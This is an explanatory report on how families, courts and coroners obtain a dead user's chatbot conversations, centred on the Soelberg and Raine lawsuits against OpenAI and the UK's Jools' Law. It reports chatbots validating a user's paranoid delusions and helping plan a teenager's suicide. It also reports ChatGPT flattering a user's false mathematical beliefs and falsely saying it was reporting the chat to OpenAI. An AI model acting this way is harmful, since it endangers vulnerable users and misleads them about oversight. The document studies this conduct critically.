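Soelberg had published some of these conversations himself. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, describe several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolls through his chats. In them ChatGPT assures him that he isn't mentally ill, agrees that people are conspiring against him and tells him he has a divine purpose. According to the complaint, as reported in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*,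 Soelberg was disturbed by a blinking printer in his mother's office, and ChatGPT told him it was a surveillance device.

The public chats contain no discussion of him killing Adams or himself. He may never have raised the subject with ChatGPT, or he may have done so in a chat he didn't publish.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December 2025. The bank says OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history. The bank also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested that Soelberg speak to a mental health professional, but it cannot confirm this without the missing chats. In its statement on the lawsuit, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and listed safety improvements, but gave no reason for withholding the history.

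OpenAI would have had a legal argument for refusing to disclose the conversations. The Stored Communications Act bans disclosing their content. The main exception is the user's consent, which Adams's executor cannot give on her son's behalf.

On 3 February 2026 a judge decided to put the bank's lawsuit and 11 other cases against OpenAI, including the Raine family's, before a single judge, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported this, while the bank and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases and barred motions about discovery until the new judge took charge, so the bank could not ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over the chats. The two sides still had to negotiate over any existing discovery disputes. It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

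### The user's estate and the victim's estate

The administrator of Soelberg's own estate, Emily Lyons, filed a separate case against OpenAI in federal court on 29 December 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause it because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

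Seeborg reasoned that the two cases could have different outcomes. A jury might find that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make a disturbed user dangerous to himself but not that it could make him dangerous to his mother. Adams's estate may therefore need the messages in the log about her and the supposed conspiracy, while Soelberg's may need those about his own life and death.

Lyons represents the account holder, so she can ask for his chats under the state digital property laws described below. She may also be able to consent to their release, which would remove OpenAI's most obvious objection to giving them to the bank. But the bank represents someone who never had an account, so it has to sue, and its case has to reach discovery.

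The two estates want similar things from OpenAI, but the interests of a victim's estate and a user's estate will often conflict. If a victim's family sued the killer's estate, whoever could release the killer's chats would have a financial reason to withhold them.

Even without the messages themselves, a record of when Soelberg used ChatGPT could help establish when the two deaths occurred. Courthouse News dates both deaths to 3 August and the discovery of the bodies to 5 August, while the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) dates the deaths to 5 August. The time of his last message would show that he was still alive then, but it would not settle when either person died.

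### US law on digital property after death

Nearly every US state, including Connecticut and California, has adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which the Uniform Law Commission drafted in 2015. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs, such as an executor. The act governs how companies respond when an executor or administrator asks for a dead user's emails, files or other digital property.

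The user's wishes come first. The act looks for them in this order:

1. a choice the user made with an online tool that the company provides for this purpose;
2. a will or other document in which the user gave instructions;
3. the company's terms of service.

The act treats the content of communications differently from a list of them, which it calls a catalogue.

| | Content of communications | List of communications |
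|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | The company discloses it only if the user consented or a court orders it | The company discloses it unless the user forbade this or a court orders otherwise |
| What the estate must send | A written request, the death certificate, proof of the representative's appointment and, unless the user chose through an online tool, a record of the user's consent | A written request, the death certificate and proof of appointment |
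| What the company may also require | Proof that the account was the user's, or a court's findings on matters such as consent | Proof that the account was the user's, or a sworn statement that the estate needs the data |

The Stored Communications Act lets a company give non-content data to private individuals without the user's consent, but generally requires consent to release the contents of messages. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the representatives of a dead man's estate could give that consent for him. The ruling allowed Yahoo to release his emails but did not require it to. In New York the same year, a court let a widower have his husband's Google contacts and calendar but not the emails.

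A list of messages is much less useful for a chatbot than for email. A list of emails names everyone the dead person wrote to, so an executor can find the bank, the landlord and the friends. In a list of chatbot messages, the other party is always the chatbot, so only the times differ. A family could learn that their daughter had used the chatbot until four in the morning for a month, but they could not read its replies.

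The legal uncertainty over chatbots could help an estate. The uniform act takes its definition of an electronic communication from federal law. If a court decided that prompts to a chatbot were not communications, an estate could argue that the chats were ordinary digital property, like a stored photograph. If that argument succeeded, the company would have to disclose them unless the user had forbidden it. The same decision would also remove one of the main legal protections users have against access by other outsiders.

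The act is also slow and wasn't written to preserve evidence. A company has 60 days to comply with a request before the estate can ask a court to enforce it. The company doesn't have to suspend deletion while the estate gathers its paperwork, and it doesn't have to hand over anything the user deleted. If Anna, the woman in the invented case, had deleted her last chat, her sister could not use the act to get it, even if a copy was still on the company's servers. She could ask for that copy in a lawsuit.

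### What the companies offer relatives

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* explains how relatives can stop a dead person's subscription charges and ask the company to delete the account, even without access to the person's email. The page does not mention a way to obtain the conversations. OpenAI's published policy on data requests doesn't provide one either, because it covers only governments and expressly excludes users and private litigants.

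A family that does not yet know the chats matter could lose them. For example, a father who only wants to stop a monthly charge may also agree to have the account deleted. The company could reduce this risk by warning relatives that deletion is permanent and offering to close the account but keep its data for a year.

OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) introduces Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets adults name a friend, relative or carer who can be alerted if automated systems and trained reviewers detect that the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. The feature is meant to warn about a living user and does not pass on chats after death. But someone who had received an alert would know that a worrying conversation existed and, if the user died, could ask a lawyer within days to demand that it be preserved.

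Google comes closer to offering the kind of online tool the uniform act describes. Its Inactive Account Manager lets a user choose up to ten people to receive data from services such as Gmail and Drive after a period of inactivity. Google's chatbot, Gemini, is used through the same account, but according to the personal website veda.ng, Google's help pages do not list Gemini's stored memories among the data a user can share. Facebook lets a chosen contact manage a dead user's profile, for example by changing the photograph. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published any procedure for relatives.

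Some bereaved parents want researchers to have the chats as well. The journalist Laura Reiley discovered that ChatGPT had discussed suicidal thoughts with her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, and helped edit her suicide note before she died in February 2025. *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* (Giacomazzo) reports that in October 2026 Reiley urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. Researchers could learn how conversations develop before a death, which a random sample of millions of chats would hardly show. To tell which replies made a difference, they would also need the chats of people in similar distress who survived.

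### How a coroner in England and Wales obtains a child's data

In England and Wales a coroner investigates the death, and the family does not have to sue anyone. Since 30 September 2025 a coroner investigating a child's death has been able to have online data frozen through Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The Chief Coroner's guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Obtaining Information Regarding the Use of Online Services*, sets out the process:

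1. The coroner asks the family, and the police where appropriate, which services the child used and under what usernames or email addresses. The family does not have to be certain.
2. The coroner writes to Ofcom with the child's name and date of birth, any known email addresses and the services that may be relevant.
3. Ofcom sends those services a data preservation notice. Each must take reasonable steps without delay to stop the deletion of what it holds about the child, or tell Ofcom that it found nothing.
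4. The service keeps the data for a year. The coroner can extend this by up to six months at a time, as often as necessary. If the coroner lets the period run out, the service may delete the data.
5. To read the data, the coroner asks the service directly or sends Ofcom a formal notice. Ofcom can then order the service to supply the information, using what it calls a coroner information notice.
6. The coroner decides which documents the family and other participants in the inquest may see, and removes anything they should not.

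The coroner can use the fifth step even if nobody asked for the data to be preserved, but the data may no longer exist. The coroner can learn through Ofcom what the child saw, why the service showed it, how the child responded and what the child wrote. For a chatbot, this would cover both sides of the conversation. Ofcom can also obtain data about a living person if it is relevant, such as someone who bullied the child.

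Keeping preservation separate from disclosure is sensible because it lets a coroner preserve an account's data in the first week, before anyone knows whether it matters, and decide months later whether anyone should read it. If the coroner decides against it, the data is deleted without being read.

Ofcom has published figures for both stages in reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (Ofcom, 2026).

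| Period | Requests to preserve data | Requests to obtain data |
|---|---|---|
| April–December 2024 | The power did not exist | 4 |
| 2025 | 26, all from 30 September onwards | 2 |
| 1 January–29 May 2026 | 93 | 7 |

Online services responded to all 119 preservation requests and supplied at least some information for all 13 requests to obtain data. But a service can comply with a preservation notice by replying that it found no account, so the figures do not show how often data survived. They also do not show how many children the requests concerned. For example, Greater Lincolnshire's coroner made all four of the 2024 requests in the same month, about four services, and they may all have concerned one death.

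Use of the system was also uneven. Coroners in only 18 districts asked for data to be preserved, and they made 44 requests in March 2026 but none in April or May. Ofcom does not explain why. It also does not name the services that received notices, so outsiders cannot tell whether any went to a chatbot company.

### Jools' Law

Bereaved parents wanted preservation to be automatic, because a coroner who has to decide whether to preserve data may not realise how quickly it disappears. Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Julian "Jools" Sweeney died in 2022, led a campaign that resulted in section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, known as Jools' Law.

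A senior coroner who learns that the body of a child aged 5 to 17 is in their area will have to notify Ofcom within five working days. The coroner need not do so if the death requires no investigation, or if information about the child's internet use is not relevant to the death. Once notified, Ofcom will issue preservation notices, which will initially last six months instead of a year.

Baroness Kidron, who had proposed a broader version, objected to the shorter period in the House of Lords. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, she said 45% of inquests take longer than six months and 18% take more than a year. The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that a shorter initial period was proportionate because automatic notices would preserve far more data about other people. She said six months should usually be enough to decide whether the data mattered, even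 if the inquest came later, and that coroners should extend the period if in doubt.

Levitt's argument is reasonable so long as coroners remember the deadline. A coroner who misses it will lose the evidence, and the families who most need that evidence may have the longest inquests. A rule that kept the data until the coroner released it would prevent this loss, but it would also keep more irrelevant data when a coroner forgot to release it.

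Most of Jools' Law was not in force by late July 2026. The only part in force, since 29 June, was a technical provision about the government's power to list the kinds of service that will receive notices automatically. The list may refer to a document that changes over time, such as continuing research into what children use. It is unclear whether the government has since brought the rest into force.

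The government's list could matter more for chatbots than the five-day deadline. Suppose a 15-year-old confides in a chatbot's temporary chat and dies that night, and the parents have never heard of the chatbot. Many companies keep such chats for 30 days, but nobody would ask for this one to be preserved in time, because under the existing system the coroner has to name the service. An automatic notice could reach the company in the second week, but only if the list covered that kind of service. Even then, a service that erases temporary chats after 72 hours would probably have nothing left.

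### Which chatbots, and why only children

Ofcom sends its notices mainly to services regulated by the Online Safety Act, which include search services and services on which users share content with one another. The Act may therefore cover a chatbot that searches the web, or a companion app on which users share the characters they create. It may not cover a chatbot that only replies to one user from its own training. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) says that Ofcom can also send notices to "certain others", but that phrase does not make clear which chatbots the notices can reach. The Chief Coroner's guidance does not mention chatbots.

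A coroner can still use general powers to demand evidence from a company the Act does not cover, but Ofcom cannot help or enforce the demand. US law is another obstacle. Kidron told the Lords that ministers had still not resolved the conflict between Ofcom's powers and the Stored Communications Act, and that the whole system depended on resolving it. The 13 answered requests suggest that the conflict has not blocked every disclosure, but they may have produced only part of what the coroner wanted, because Ofcom counts a partial answer as a response.

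Preservation notices do not cover adults. If Anna had lived in Manchester, her coroner could have demanded her chats but could not have asked Ofcom to have them preserved. Ofcom can write a report to help with an inquest into an adult's death, but it had issued none by July 2026.

Levitt gave no reason for leaving adults out, and the possible reasons are not convincing grounds for letting their data be deleted. Parents of dead children campaigned for the system, and Parliament built it around them. Including adults would preserve much more data about other people, since most of the roughly 6,000 people who die by suicide in England and Wales each year are adults. Adults also have a stronger claim than young children to privacy from their relatives. But preserving data does not by itself let the family read it. Parliament could extend preservation to adults whose deaths a coroner is investigating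 and set a stricter test for disclosure.

### What late evidence did to an inquest

Julian Sweeney died on 13 April 2022 from a self-inflicted injury. He had seemed normal that day, and that evening he messaged a friend about playing a video game. Police examined his phone, tablet and computer. An officer also asked TikTok for his data, but the company would not release it without a court order, and she could not get one because she was not investigating a serious enough crime.

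Nobody had seen Julian's TikTok data before the final inquest hearing, which took less than half an hour. The assistant coroner recorded that there was no suicide note and that Julian's family could not explain why he might have killed himself.

Roome kept investigating and hired experts, who were highly critical of the police examination. She thinks Julian may have been attempting an online challenge and had not meant to die. She needed the Attorney General's permission to ask the High Court for a new inquest. In July 2026, more than four years after his death, the court ordered one because the first inquiry had been inadequate and there was new evidence (Doughty Street Chambers, 2026).

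Several of the judges' reasons concerned Julian's use of social media and how little the first investigation had learned about it. The judges also cited possible new witnesses and Roome's account of the position in which she had found her son. Doughty Street Chambers thinks either of these might have justified a new inquest by itself.

TikTok has confirmed that it kept some of Julian's data, so the new coroner may be able to read it. No one knows yet whether the data will change the conclusion. It may show that Roome's son saw something dangerous, or only that he watched the same videos as his friends. If he had deleted a chatbot conversation, it would almost certainly have been gone within weeks.

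The barristers conclude from the case that a coroner will find it hard to justify not asking for the data, because a coroner cannot know how useful it will be before seeing it. This applies especially to chatbots, because the Court of Appeal held in 2023 that a coroner may look at what contributed to a person's declining mental health before deciding whether it caused the death. Months of conversations could therefore be relevant, even if the last one was about an unrelated subject such as homework.

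### The privacy of the dead and of the people they mention

Dead users may have told a chatbot things they kept from their families. A daughter's chats might reveal an abortion, or abuse by the relative who now administers her estate. The GDPR does not protect her after her death, and she can no longer explain what she meant. Disclosure can harm living users if the thought of their parents reading everything makes them less willing to tell a chatbot, or anyone, that they want to die. This is true even if, as some people would say, the dead can no longer be harmed.

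The chats also mention other people, most of whom are alive. Soelberg told ChatGPT that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's vents. According to the bank, ChatGPT also told him that delivery drivers, shop staff and police officers were working against him. Publishing the full history would repeat false accusations against people who had no part in the case, some of whom the public might be able to identify.

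A family has a strong claim to the conversations when they want to know how their relative died and whether the chatbot contributed. They may also be the only people with enough reason to pursue a fault that could hurt other users. But they don't usually need every conversation. A parent investigating a death in June has little need to read what their son asked about his sexuality two years earlier, unless the chatbot brought it up again.

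An intermediary can read the conversations before the family does. In England and Wales, the coroner reads the data first and redacts what the family should not see. Under the US uniform act, if an estate wants only part of an account and separating that part would be too burdensome for the company, a court can limit disclosure to certain dates or read everything in private before deciding. Both methods depend on someone having the time and skill to read a very long log. Doughty Street Chambers doubts that coroners' courts are technically equipped for this and warns that adults can completely misunderstand young people's messages.

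Companies could avoid some of these disputes by asking users in advance who, if anyone, should receive their chats after death. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already asks adults to name someone to alert, and the company could add this question. Under the uniform act, the user's answer would generally override a will. But many people would never answer, and someone planning to die might choose nobody.

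A refusal should count for less when the user has killed someone else. Soelberg could have chosen to keep his chats from his family, but Adams had no say in what he and ChatGPT wrote about her. Her estate needs the conversations to find out whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a judge could protect the other people named in them without withholding the messages about her.

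## What selected excerpts show and what the full record adds

Adam Raine's parents searched his devices after he died by suicide on 11 April 2025 and found months of chats with ChatGPT, so they did not have to ask OpenAI for them. They sued the company that August. His parents quote replies from the log that helped him plan his death, while OpenAI counts replies in the same log that told him to get help. Both can be accurate, because the log runs to thousands of messages and the public has seen only what one side or the other chose to release.

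### What the Raines quote and count

In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine say their 16-year-old son, Adam, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was discussing suicide with it by winter. They quote dozens of messages, many with a date and some with a time. On 27 March 2025, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a noose in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT replied, "Please don't leave the noose out". Two weeks later, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

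By the lawyers' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The second count is weaker evidence than it seems because ChatGPT usually writes far more than its users do. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who has also sued OpenAI, got about 11 words back for every word he typed. If Adam's chats were similar, ChatGPT mentioned suicide less often per word than he did. Its count may also include replies that referred Adam to the main US helpline, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, because the name contains the word.

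Other families count words too. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told a reporter that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. The significance of that count depends heavily on how long the sessions were and who used the words first.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. These weekly figures are better evidence than a word count because they show a change over time. But Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March, and more messages would produce more flags even if their content stayed the same. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less for self-harm, and his last photograph,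 of a noose, scored 0%.

The family sued before discovery, so their lawyers may have obtained these scores by running the chats through the public version of OpenAI's software. If so, the scores show what the software could detect, and investigators would still need OpenAI's own files to learn what the company recorded at the time.

### OpenAI's "full reading"

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025, arguing that a "full reading" of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it.

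Nobody seems to dispute that ChatGPT often referred Adam to a helpline. His father saw such messages "again and again" in the log, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The Raines' lawyers mention the referrals only briefly. When quoting one exchange, they replace ChatGPT's first reply with a bracketed note that it "[i]nitially resists, providing crisis resources". They then quote at length the dangerous answer it gave after Adam offered a different reason for asking.

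The log could correct two other weaknesses in the complaint. The complaint quotes one reply from the last conversation twice. In the first quotation, near the beginning of the complaint, ChatGPT confirms that what Adam has set up could kill someone, and the sentence ends with a full stop. In the second, many pages later, the sentence continues "but only under the right conditions". The extra words hardly make the reply safer, but the first quotation doesn't show that anything is missing. The complaint also dates one exchange about Adam's parents to five days before his death in one place and to the day before his death in another.

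OpenAI objects that the Raines used "selective portions" of the chats, though its own count of more than 100 referrals to help is also a selection from them. The company submitted the transcripts under seal, so the judge can read them but the public can't. This protects Adam's privacy but also prevents outsiders from checking the company's own "full reading".

The closest thing to an outside check was the Washington Post's analysis of Adam's account data, which the family's lawyers provided. It found that ChatGPT warned against suicide 74 times and mentioned hanging 243 times, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The Post's headline, *74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of hanging* (2025), gives both numbers equal weight. OpenAI's higher figure for referrals could also be correct, since the Post may have counted only explicit warnings and OpenAI may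 have counted every suggestion that Adam talk to someone.

The case is still at an early stage. Judge Ethan Schulman oversees it along with the other cases grouped in February 2026, and on 4 August he approved a team of lawyers to lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen lawsuits by July and that the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. On 1 December KQED still described OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

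### What the whole transcript could settle

The transcript would settle most arguments about what Adam and ChatGPT wrote, and few of the arguments about OpenAI.

| Disputed point | What the transcript would show | What else a court would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lawyers leave out words that change a quotation's meaning? | The missing words | Nothing |
| How often, and when, did ChatGPT tell Adam to get help? | Every referral and its time | An agreed definition of a referral |
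| Did ChatGPT turn him against confiding in his mother? | Its advice, including that it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her for now | A judgement about the advice as a whole |
| Was he suicidal before he used ChatGPT? | That he told ChatGPT he was | Medical records and people who knew him |
| Did OpenAI know he was in danger? | What its software had a chance to detect | Safety flags and records of any staff review |
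| Did ChatGPT cause his death? | What it wrote before he died | Evidence about the rest of his life, and expert opinion |

The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market. The evidence for that would have to come from test results, internal messages and the people who decided to release the model, because the transcript can't show it. Lawyers for several of the other families expect to go through terabytes of data, according to their petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and one user's chats would be a tiny part of that.

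### The rule of completeness

Under the rule of completeness, when one side puts part of a document or conversation into evidence, the other side can have more of it admitted so that the excerpt doesn't mislead. Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers any other part that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. The Raine case is in a California court, where section 356 of the state's Evidence Code lets the opponent bring in the rest of a conversation on the same subject.

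If the Raines' lawyer read ChatGPT's last reply to the jury, OpenAI could ask the court to admit a referral from earlier that night. It probably could not use the rule to add Adam's chemistry homework, which is on a different subject. A referral from December would be harder to decide because it concerns suicide but came four months earlier, and the family could argue that it does not help explain the final exchange.

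The rule helps only a party that knows what the other side has left out. OpenAI and the Raines both have Adam's log. The bank that represents Suzanne Adams's estate has only the chats her son published, so if OpenAI quoted others, the bank would have to get the full history through discovery before it could use the rule.

A complaint is outside the rule because it contains allegations, not evidence. California requires lawyers to have factual support for their allegations, but not to include facts that help the other side. A judge deciding early on whether a case can proceed generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so a selective complaint can get a case as far as discovery.

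The rule also doesn't apply to press releases or news stories. The Raines' side announced the lawsuit in Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), which opens by alleging that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam's plans. When Fortune covered the case the next day, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the filing. OpenAI gave its figure of more than 100 referrals three months later, and many readers of the first stories will never have seen it.

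Extending the rule to journalism would be a mistake. A newspaper could then quote a conversation only if it also printed whatever the company thought fair, and a company with the only full copy could choose that material as selectively as anyone else. It is simpler for reporters to state who supplied the log, whether they read all of it, and how many messages it contained.

### Two accurate accounts of one transcript

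Suppose Anna, the woman in the invented case who died after confiding in a chatbot, had kept all her chats and her family had obtained them. The log has 3,000 exchanges, each a message and a reply. The chatbot referred her to help 100 times and gave 30 harmful replies, such as praise for her plans or advice to hide them.

The company says its chatbot urged Anna to get help 100 times, more than three times for every harmful reply, and that 99% of its replies contained nothing harmful. The family's lawyer quotes the 30 harmful replies one after another, ending with one from the night she died. Although neither side has invented or altered anything, a reader of the company's account would think the safeguards mostly worked, while a reader of the lawyer's would think there were none.

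Sorting the same exchanges by date gives a better picture:

| Period | Exchanges | Messages in which Anna mentioned suicide | Referrals to help | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 and 2 | 1,000 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Months 3 and 4 | 1,000 | 80 | 48 | 5 |
| Month 5 | 700 | 80 | 12 | 10 |
| Last two weeks | 300 | 80 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 3,000 | 280 | 100 | 30 |

If each referral answered a message about suicide, the chatbot referred Anna to help 90% of the time at first and 5% of the time in her last two weeks. Harmful replies rose from none to one in 20. The company's total of 100 referrals is correct, but 84 of them came in the first four months. The family's quotations represent the last two weeks better than the whole relationship.

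If the order were reversed, the same totals would support the company, because the harmful replies would have come at the beginning and an update might have fixed the fault months before Anna died. The model version attached to each reply would help distinguish the effect of an update from a slow decline.

*Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions". That is a reason to look for a slow decline, which tests with single questions would miss. The article also describes a study in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three regularly refused to answer the six riskiest, but the researchers didn't try any longer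 conversations. A similar test of Anna's chatbot might have found only how it behaved in her first two months.

The order of messages also matters, because a company's total includes referrals that came just before a dangerous answer and did not prevent it, as in the exchange that the Raines' lawyers shortened. One reply can also contain both a helpline number and harmful advice. If 10 of Anna's 30 harmful replies included the number, the company could count them as referrals, and only 90 of its 100 referrals would have been free of harmful advice.

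Timestamps show the gaps between messages, which the text alone doesn't. If Anna sent nothing for six hours after being referred to a helpline, she may have slept or called someone. If she wrote again within ten seconds, she probably hadn't called the helpline.

### What people have learned from complete histories

In August 2025 the New York Times published *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, in which Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation took up about 300 hours over 21 days and convinced Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The reporters showed parts of the transcript to specialists, including a mathematician and a psychiatrist.

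Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his ideas were real, and it kept reassuring him. One such reply on its own might look like clumsy encouragement, and only the full log shows how ChatGPT repeatedly overcame his doubts. Hill and Freedman also gave parts of the conversation to Claude and Gemini, which continued it in much the same way. This suggests that the earlier messages strongly influenced each new reply, and that the problem was not unique to ChatGPT.

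Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later obtained the transcript from Brooks and ran classifiers on 200 of ChatGPT's messages. They marked more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. Adler also found that ChatGPT had told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. Someone who read the log without the company's records might have believed that OpenAI had ignored a warning.

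Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) did something similar with more people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and classified the messages using 28 features. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Such claims were much more common in longer conversations. That could mean that long conversations weaken the safeguards, or that people talk longer to a chatbot that claims to have feelings.

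These percentages describe 19 people whom the researchers chose because something had gone wrong. Many came from a support group, and others had already appeared in the news. The study can show how a delusion develops, but not how often chatbots cause one or whether the same replies are harmless to most people.

Studies of ordinary users have a different problem, which is that their participants volunteer. The 80 people who gave their ChatGPT data to Dash and colleagues, and the 300 in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, had agreed to let strangers examine it. People with something painful or embarrassing in their chats are more likely to refuse, or to delete those chats first, which biases the results just as deleted logs bias a large sample. People who have died are missing unless a relative has their logs and offers them.

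The San Francisco cases could eventually give experts dozens of complete histories to compare. The families' lawyers say the first eight cases involve the same version of ChatGPT, according to the petition in San Francisco Superior Court. This would help experts find out whether safeguards failed in the same way for different people. But all of these users, or their relatives, believe ChatGPT seriously harmed them, so the sample has the same bias as the group of 19 users.

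### Why press reports give no rate

Most of what the public knows about chatbots and self-harm comes from news stories, which several public databases collect. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tested what such records can show. They asked how many conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm, in 2024 and in 2025, included a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them.

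The search covered two databases, the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A language model picked out the matching reports from the AI Incident Database.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching reports | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, estimated harms in those reports | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD database, matching reports | 8 | 77 |
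| OECD database, separate cases after a check by hand | 1 | 3 |

The two reports from 2024 in the first database each described a suicide. Of the 12 from 2025, only six were about individuals. Three described safety tests and three were broader stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Two of the broader stories accounted for almost all of the increase from 2 harms to at least 10,014. Removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD database reduced its 77 reports to three cases.

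A rise from one case to three could mean that chatbots became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that reporters became more interested after the first lawsuits. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts combine all three. Press databases also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English, so they are more likely to include a death that led to a lawsuit than a case in which a chatbot talked a user out of seeing a doctor.

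The databases also don't record how many people are at risk. About 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, and more than a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT every week. At the average rate, around 70,000 of its users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A handful of press reports can't show whether the true number is higher or lower.

Mengesha and colleagues had to use company data to get a rate. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had compared how well different models responded. The researchers combined this with web traffic figures and estimated that US users had 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.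 The number of bad responses therefore rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

This is the opposite of what the press counts seem to suggest, but the estimate is weak too. It applies the same 0.15% figure to every chatbot and to both years, so the increase in risky conversations comes entirely from growth in use. The assumed failure rate of 60% comes from conversations OpenAI described as challenging, and chatbots presumably do better in easier ones. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% chance that use was growing while the harm per conversation fell or stayed level, and a 10% chance that the harm per conversation was rising. The remaining 32% was inconclusive.

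They conclude that this kind of harm is too private to measure through incident reports, and that researchers need surveys and data from the companies. Press databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong, because one well-documented death is enough to show that a safeguard can fail.

### What a full log cannot show, and who it can hurt

Even a complete and authentic log doesn't show what Adam Raine would have done without ChatGPT. He told it that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Without it, he might still have died, he might have confided in his mother, which ChatGPT advised against, or he might have died sooner because he had nothing to talk to. The log contains evidence for each possibility and can't rule out any of them.

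A California jury would normally decide whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, and it wouldn't need to be certain. ChatGPT could be a substantial factor even if there were other causes, but generally not if he would have died without it. Jurors would therefore have to judge what would have happened without ChatGPT, using the log together with evidence from his family, friends and doctors, and research on how people in similar distress respond to different replies.

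Publishing the whole log would let everyone check both sides' claims, but could hurt people. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe suicide methods in detail, because vulnerable readers may copy them. The Raines' complaint, which anyone can download, already repeats some of the dangerous information ChatGPT gave their son. The full log presumably contains more, along with whatever he wrote about his siblings and friends.

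A court could avoid most of this harm by having a neutral expert read the sealed transcript and publish a table like Anna's, showing the weekly number of referrals and harmful replies and how the expert defined each. The Raines and OpenAI would probably argue about the definitions, but the public could at least see whether ChatGPT's referrals came early or late without reading a teenager's messages.

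## How flight recorder rules compare

After a serious airliner accident in the United States, government investigators listen to the cockpit recording in private and publish only the relevant parts of a transcript. A neutral expert who read a sealed chat log for a court would do much the same job. Aviation law also specifies in advance what a recorder must capture and who may hear the recording, while the law on chatbots mostly leaves such decisions to companies and judges.

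### What the two recorders capture

An airliner carries two crash-resistant recorders. The flight data recorder stores the aircraft's altitude, speed, heading and other flight data. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, the pilots' conversation and other sounds in the cockpit. Engine noise and the clicks of switches can help investigators work out what was happening and when.

Regulators, rather than airlines or manufacturers, set the minimum that a flight recorder must record. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airliners built since August 2002 to record at least 88 kinds of measurement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that its member countries are expected to write into their own law.

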